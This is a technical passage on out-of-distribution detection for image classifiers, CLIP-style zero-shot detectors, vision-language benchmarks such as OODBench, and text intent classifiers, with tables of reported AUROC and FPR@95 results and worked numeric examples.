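| Input | Task's labels | Fine-tuning data | Pretraining data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photograph of a squirrel | Outside | Outside | Inside |
| Charcoal drawing of a robin | Inside | Outside | Probably inside |
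| Robin in a new kind of thermal image | Inside | Outside | Probably outside |

The labels matter most if the developer wants to avoid wrong names, so the system should reject the squirrel even if the pretraining data contained thousands of squirrels. The last column is the hardest to fill in, because few developers can search somebody else's pretraining data.

A vision-language model that answers questions about any picture has no fixed list of labels, because it can use any word as a class. In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody can verify that the classes in a test set are unseen for such a model, and that looking for extremely rare classes would make the test less relevant to real use.

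### Familiar images outside the task

Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Pre-Trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, studied inputs like the squirrel, which they call PT-OOD. These inputs resemble the pretraining data in appearance and class but belong to none of the task's classes.

All their main networks were pretrained on ImageNet-1K, some with its labels and some without (self-supervised). Miyai and colleagues then kept each network fixed and trained only a new last layer, for example to recognise the CIFAR-10 classes. The PT-OOD images were new photographs of ImageNet classes, in sets of 30 and 20 classes, without those that overlapped with the task. These are the AUROCs of maximum softmax probability with CIFAR-10 as the task:

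| Network and pretraining | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 30 ImageNet classes | 20 ImageNet classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, with labels | 90.7% | 0.883 | 0.958 | 0.950 |
| ResNet-50, BYOL (no labels) | 92.2% | 0.866 | 0.860 | 0.870 |
| ResNet-50, MoCo v2 (no labels) | 90.4% | 0.848 | 0.694 | 0.734 |
| Vision Transformer, with labels | 92.5% | 0.907 | 0.982 | 0.978 |
| Vision Transformer, DINO (no labels) | 92.3% | 0.861 | 0.800 | 0.839 |

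Pretraining on the OOD classes helped when it used labels and seems to have hurt when it didn't. The networks were about equally accurate on CIFAR-10, so accuracy doesn't explain the difference.

Miyai and colleagues attribute it to how the pretrained features are arranged. Training with labels pulls pictures of the same class together, so pictures of an unneeded class stay in a compact group away from the CIFAR-10 classes. Self-supervised training leaves them more scattered, and some end up in a region the new last layer assigns to "truck" or "dog".

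The test sets in the table differ in sharpness as well as familiarity. The small CIFAR-100 images had to be enlarged, like those of CIFAR-10, whereas the ImageNet photographs are sharp. Comparing networks on the same test set avoids this problem, so the gap between rows is better evidence than the gap between columns.

The detector also mattered. With MoCo v2 pretraining and CIFAR-100 as the task, AUROC on the 30 ImageNet classes was 0.492 for maximum softmax probability, 0.349 for energy and 0.172 for GradNorm. For SwAV, another self-supervised method, DICE raised AUROC from 0.717 to 0.967, close to the 0.987 it reached with labelled pretraining. A better detector can therefore remove most of the disadvantage for some networks, but DICE reached only 0.637 with MoCo v2.

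Miyai and colleagues recommend applying a detector such as KNN directly to the pretrained features, bypassing the new last layer, which keeps only the information that helps separate the task's classes. The features underneath can still distinguish a squirrel from a bird. They also found that CLIP is vulnerable to familiar OOD inputs and offer the same explanation.

### Comparing an image with names

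CLIP can classify an image without fine-tuning by comparing it with a short caption for each ID class, such as "a photo of a dog". Zero-shot detection computes the familiarity score from the same cosine similarities between the image and the captions, so the developer needs only the names of the ID classes.

MCM applies softmax to the similarities and uses the largest result. Suppose the ID classes are "dog" and "cat", and two photographs have these invented similarities:

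| Photograph | "Dog" | "Cat" | MCM score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.520 |
| Wolf | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.520 |

The wolf is a slightly worse match for both names, but softmax depends only on the difference between the two similarities, which is 0.08 for each photograph. MCM therefore gives both photographs the same score.

One remedy is to add the names of possible outliers. NegLabel takes them from WordNet, and a later method called EOE asks a language model to invent them. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Also You Need*, give the score for this approach as

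S(x) = (largest probability of an ID name) − β · (largest probability of an outlier name)

They compute the probabilities over all names together and set β to 0.25. Suppose the added name is "wolf", with a similarity of 0.26 to the dog photograph and 0.32 to the wolf photograph. The scores are then 0.263 for the dog and 0.250 for the wolf, so a threshold can separate them. This works only if the added names, whether chosen by a person or generated by a model, include "wolf" or something close to it.

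Xu and colleagues' own method, MM-OOD, gives images as well as text to a multimodal language model, and it generates names differently for near-OOD and far-OOD data. For near-OOD data, it picks the most typical photograph of each ID class and asks the model for similar classes that could be confused with it. The same procedure worked badly for far-OOD data, because the model kept proposing things that resembled the photograph. The far-OOD version therefore has more steps:

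1. A language model groups the ID classes into a few broad categories and proposes names of unrelated things.
2. An image generator draws a picture of one of them.
3. The multimodal model receives this picture and proposes the final outlier names.

Xu and colleagues tested the far-OOD version with four sets of ID classes. The OOD images were iNaturalist plants, textures and two collections of scenes. The table gives the average FPR@95, with 12 outlier names per ID class for EOE and MM-OOD:

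| ID classes | MCM | Largest similarity | EOE | MM-OOD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birds | 13.9% | 3.9% | 3.8% | 3.9% |
| Cars | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Food | 3.0% | 1.9% | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| Cats and dogs | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Average | 5.8% | 1.6% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

MM-OOD's advantage here comes entirely from the food classes, although Xu and colleagues say that it consistently beats earlier methods. Without those classes, it averages 1.54%, slightly worse than EOE (1.46%) and the largest similarity (1.48%), which is the similarity of the best-matching ID name and uses no outlier names. These tests are also almost saturated, so they can barely show whether invented names help.

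### Why rankings don't carry over to other domains

Most zero-shot detectors were developed and compared on ImageNet. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) tested whether the detectors' ranking holds for other ID classes. They applied seven detectors to CLIP with 17 ID datasets, including birds, satellite images, digits and drawings. In further experiments, they replaced CLIP with two newer image–text models, SigLIP2 and PE-Core.

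The table gives the FPR@95 for five of the detectors with CLIP. Mahalanobis distance uses unlabelled ID images, with CLIP's predictions as their labels.

| ID dataset | MCM | Largest similarity | Energy | Mahalanobis distance | NegLabel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-1K | 61% | 75% | 97% | 96% | 47% |
| CUB (birds) | 23% | 2% | 21% | 2% | 2% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 98% | 61% | 22% | 0% | 38% |
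| Clip art | 85% | 97% | 100% | 37% | 37% |
| CIFAR-100 | 83% | 65% | 78% | 39% | 89% |
| MNIST (digits) | 32% | 24% | 33% | 0% | 70% |
| Average of 16 datasets | 56% | 51% | 68% | 35% | 37% |

NegLabel is the best of the five on ImageNet-1K and the worst on CIFAR-100 and MNIST. Mahalanobis distance has the lowest average but accepts almost everything on ImageNet-1K. The best of the five detectors that use only class names also varied across the three image–text models in 7 of 13 comparisons.

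De la Jara and colleagues explain the reversals with three factors. Level is the similarity between an image and its best-matching ID name. Sharpness is how far that similarity exceeds the average over all ID names. Corpus coverage, which matters for NegLabel and similar methods, is how well the external word list covers what differs between ID and OOD images.

MCM measures sharpness. If K is the number of names and T a temperature much larger than the differences between similarities, then

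MCM ≈ 1/K + (largest similarity − average similarity) / (K·T)

For the dog above, with T = 1, this gives 1/2 + 0.04/2 = 0.520. The result doesn't depend on the level, which is why the wolf got the same score.

Sharpness works fairly well on ImageNet, where an ID image usually matches one of a thousand names much better than the rest. It fails on EuroSAT because even ID satellite images don't clearly match any one name. Level works better for birds because a photograph of a bird is similar to bird names in general, whether or not one species stands out, and a photograph of a chair isn't.

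Energy behaves very differently here than with a conventional classifier, where it does about as well as softmax on near-OOD data. Such a classifier's logits can differ by many units, so the largest one dominates the energy score. Cosine similarities are so close together that −E(x) is roughly log K plus their average. On ImageNet-1K, that average covers a thousand class names, nearly all of them wrong for any given image.

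The ranking can change with the number of names, even if the type of image stays the same. When De la Jara and colleagues used random subsets of the ImageNet classes, the largest similarity fell further behind MCM as the number of names grew.

Corpus coverage explains NegLabel's results less precisely. Compared with MCM, NegLabel lowered FPR@95 by 13.1 percentage points on ImageNet but raised it by 38.4 on MNIST. The method selects words that are unlike the ID names, yet 89.5% to 93.0% of the selected words were the same as for ImageNet. The selection therefore hardly adapts to the task, but this overlap doesn't show which missing words would have helped with digits.

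Every detector accepts more than 80% of OOD images for at least one dataset, but overlapping classes may inflate some of these rates. Most of the ID datasets share one pool of OOD photographs, the OpenOOD sets for ImageNet-1K, and De la Jara and colleagues did not remove classes that overlap with the other ID datasets. The largest-similarity detector exceeds 80% only for clip art, paintings, sketches and infographics, where some of the OOD photographs may show the same kinds of object as the ID pictures. Five of the seven detectors also exceed 80% on ImageNet-1K or CIFAR-100, which have their own OOD sets, so the general conclusion doesn't depend on the overlap.

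The shared pool also complicates the comparison of near-OOD and far-OOD data. SSB-hard and NINCO count as near-OOD even when the ID images come from satellites. The datasets with their own OOD sets are more informative. This is MCM's FPR@95 on some of them:

| ID dataset | OOD set | CLIP | SigLIP2 | PE-Core |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard (near) | 88.7% | 79.2% | 85.3% |
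| ImageNet-1K | NINCO (near) | 79.9% | 65.8% | 71.0% |
| ImageNet-1K | iNaturalist plants (far) | 31.9% | 30.5% | 28.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (near) | 35.6% | 31.8% | 18.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers (far) | 1.6% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 (near) | 88.7% | 87.3% | 52.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | MNIST digits (far) | 61.8% | 100.0% | 8.2% |

Pretraining on web data has not closed the gap between near-OOD and far-OOD data, at least for this detector. On ImageNet-1K, all three models accept more than twice as many near-OOD images as plant images. The last row shows that far-OOD data can also be hard, since MCM with SigLIP2 accepted every handwritten digit as a CIFAR-100 object.

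To fix this, De la Jara and colleagues require an image to pass three tests. They convert the detector's own score, the level and the sharpness to percentiles among ID images and use the lowest of the three as the image's score. An image at the 60th percentile for the detector, the 55th for sharpness and the 2nd for level therefore scores 0.02. This lowered MCM's average FPR@95 with CLIP from 42.6% to 30.5% on five standard tasks. It also narrowed the gap between the best and worst of the five detectors that use only class names from 29.9 points to 3.3. Adding random noise as an extra test made MCM worse, so the improvement doesn't come merely from being stricter.

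The rule helps less with images close to the training data. On ImageNet-1K with CLIP, it cut the share of plant images accepted from 31.9% to 16.0%, but the share of SSB-hard images accepted fell only from 88.7% to 85.5%. A near-OOD image can be typical in all three respects, in which case none of the tests rejects it. The rule also made results worse in 55 of 135 combinations of detector, model and task, by up to 16 points. A milder version avoided most of this damage, but De la Jara and colleagues chose its strength after seeing the failures.

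### Wrong answers are not missed warnings

OODBench instead tests whether vision-language models answer correctly when an object is inconspicuous or looks unusual. Its pictures come from ordinary datasets of everyday scenes and street views. Lin and colleagues count an object as OOD if it has little to do with the main subject of the picture or appears in an unusual form. The object classes are common, so most of the test is closer to shifted ID than to near-OOD.

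They selected the objects with two image–text models, CLIP and BLIP-2. A model flags a pair of a picture and a class name if either of these holds:

- The model's score for the pair is below 0.05.
- Some other class name scores higher for the same picture.

Pairs flagged by only one model form the simple set (about 22,000 questions), and pairs flagged by both form the hard set (about 18,000). People then checked samples. Under the second condition, a traffic light in a picture dominated by a bus would count as OOD only because "bus" scores higher.

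For each pair, Lin and colleagues asked whether the picture contains the object and also whether it does not contain it, so a model that always says "yes" gets 50%. These are the accuracies of six of the ten models:

| Model | ID | Simple set | Hard set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 73.4% | 65.1% |
| Gemini | 91.1% | 71.8% | 63.5% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 92.7% | 68.7% | 66.3% |
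| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.7% | 72.4% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.4% | 64.7% | 68.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 84.8% | 64.5% | 63.2% |

Accuracy on the hard set is 22 to 33 points lower than on ID pairs. Lin and colleagues write that every model does worse on the hard set than on the simple one, but Qwen2.5-VL did better on it. The models are old by late-2026 standards (GPT-4o, for example, came out in 2024), so these scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do.

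Asking the models to reason step by step raised Gemini's accuracy on the hard set from 63.5% to 73.5% but lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary ID pairs from 92.0% to 78.1%.

Part of the fall in accuracy comes from how Lin and colleagues chose the pairs. Objects that two models match poorly to their names are likely to be small, hidden or hard to recognise, and a third model will often do poorly on them too. Replacing the two selecting models with others changed accuracy by no more than about two points, so the result doesn't depend on CLIP and BLIP-2 in particular. But any set of difficult pictures would lower accuracy, even if they all came from the training distribution.

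OODBench's questions allow only "yes" or "no", so its accuracies don't measure whether a model can detect which of its answers are doubtful. A model that answers 65% of the questions correctly could be safe to use if it reliably flagged the doubtful answers, while one that answers 95% correctly could give no warning about its errors.

### Topic and style in text

Text has the same two kinds of shift as images. Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP*, use the term "non-semantic shift" when only the domain or style is new. A common application is intent classification, in which an assistant decides which of its supported tasks a user is asking for. For a banking assistant that can report account balances but knows nothing about pensions, the four cases might look like this:

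| | Familiar wording | Unfamiliar wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supported request | ID: "What is my account balance?" | Shifted ID: "yo how much cash have i got left" |
| Unsupported request | Near-OOD: "What is my pension balance?" | Far-OOD: "Write a sonnet about owls." |

The pension question differs from a supported one by one word, and an assistant that accepts it may report the wrong balance. The slang question shares almost no words with the ID example but has the same answer. A detector that responds mainly to wording would get both wrong.

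Methods for producing near-OOD images have counterparts in text. Lang and colleagues describe methods that replace or mask the words most closely tied to an ID class, which could turn "account balance" into "pension balance". Other methods average the feature vectors of two requests with different intents. This avoids visible artifacts like the transparent cats and trucks in blended photographs, but nobody can read the resulting vector to check whether it is really OOD.

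Language models add the problem of pretraining. A large model's training text will contain countless questions about pensions, so the pension question is OOD only with respect to the assistant's tasks. One way to use this broad knowledge is to compare two versions of the same model. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, describe a detector that scores a text by the ratio of its likelihood under a fine-tuned model to its likelihood under the original. On a logarithmic scale, the ratio becomes a difference:

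S(x) = log p(x | fine-tuned model) − log p(x | original model)

Some invented values show what the subtraction does:

| Request | Original model | Fine-tuned model | S(x) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "What is my account balance?" | −20 | −8 | 12 |
| The same question in a long, rambling message | −60 | −45 | 15 |
| "What is my pension balance?" | −22 | −12 | 10 |
| "Write a sonnet about owls." | −24 | −26 | −2 |

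Used alone, the fine-tuned model gives the rambling message the lowest likelihood, because every extra word makes a text less likely. Subtracting the original model's value removes most of this effect, much as relative Mahalanobis distance removes variation that all images share. The sonnet then stands out clearly, but the pension question may not, because fine-tuning on questions about balances makes that question more likely too.

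Whether fine-tuning helps seems to depend on how far the OOD text is from the ID text. Lang and colleagues report an experiment by Uppaal and colleagues (2023) in which pretrained language models detected OOD text better without fine-tuning when the ID and OOD texts came from clearly different datasets. The survey by Yang and colleagues, which covers work up to May 2025, summarises a study in which LLaMA language models detected OOD text well without fine-tuning, but fine-tuning on ID text could improve detection further. In that study, a simple cosine distance between feature vectors was highly effective. The findings are compatible if fine-tuning mainly helps with requests close to the supported ones, but neither survey gives scores that would test this.

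Shifts over time are harder to detect from the input. Yang and colleagues give the example of asking a model trained before 2023 which team Lionel Messi plays for. The model may answer Paris Saint-Germain, although he has since moved to Inter Miami. The question's wording and topic are the same as before his move, so a detector that measures how unusual the question is would accept it. The system needs newer information to avoid the mistake.
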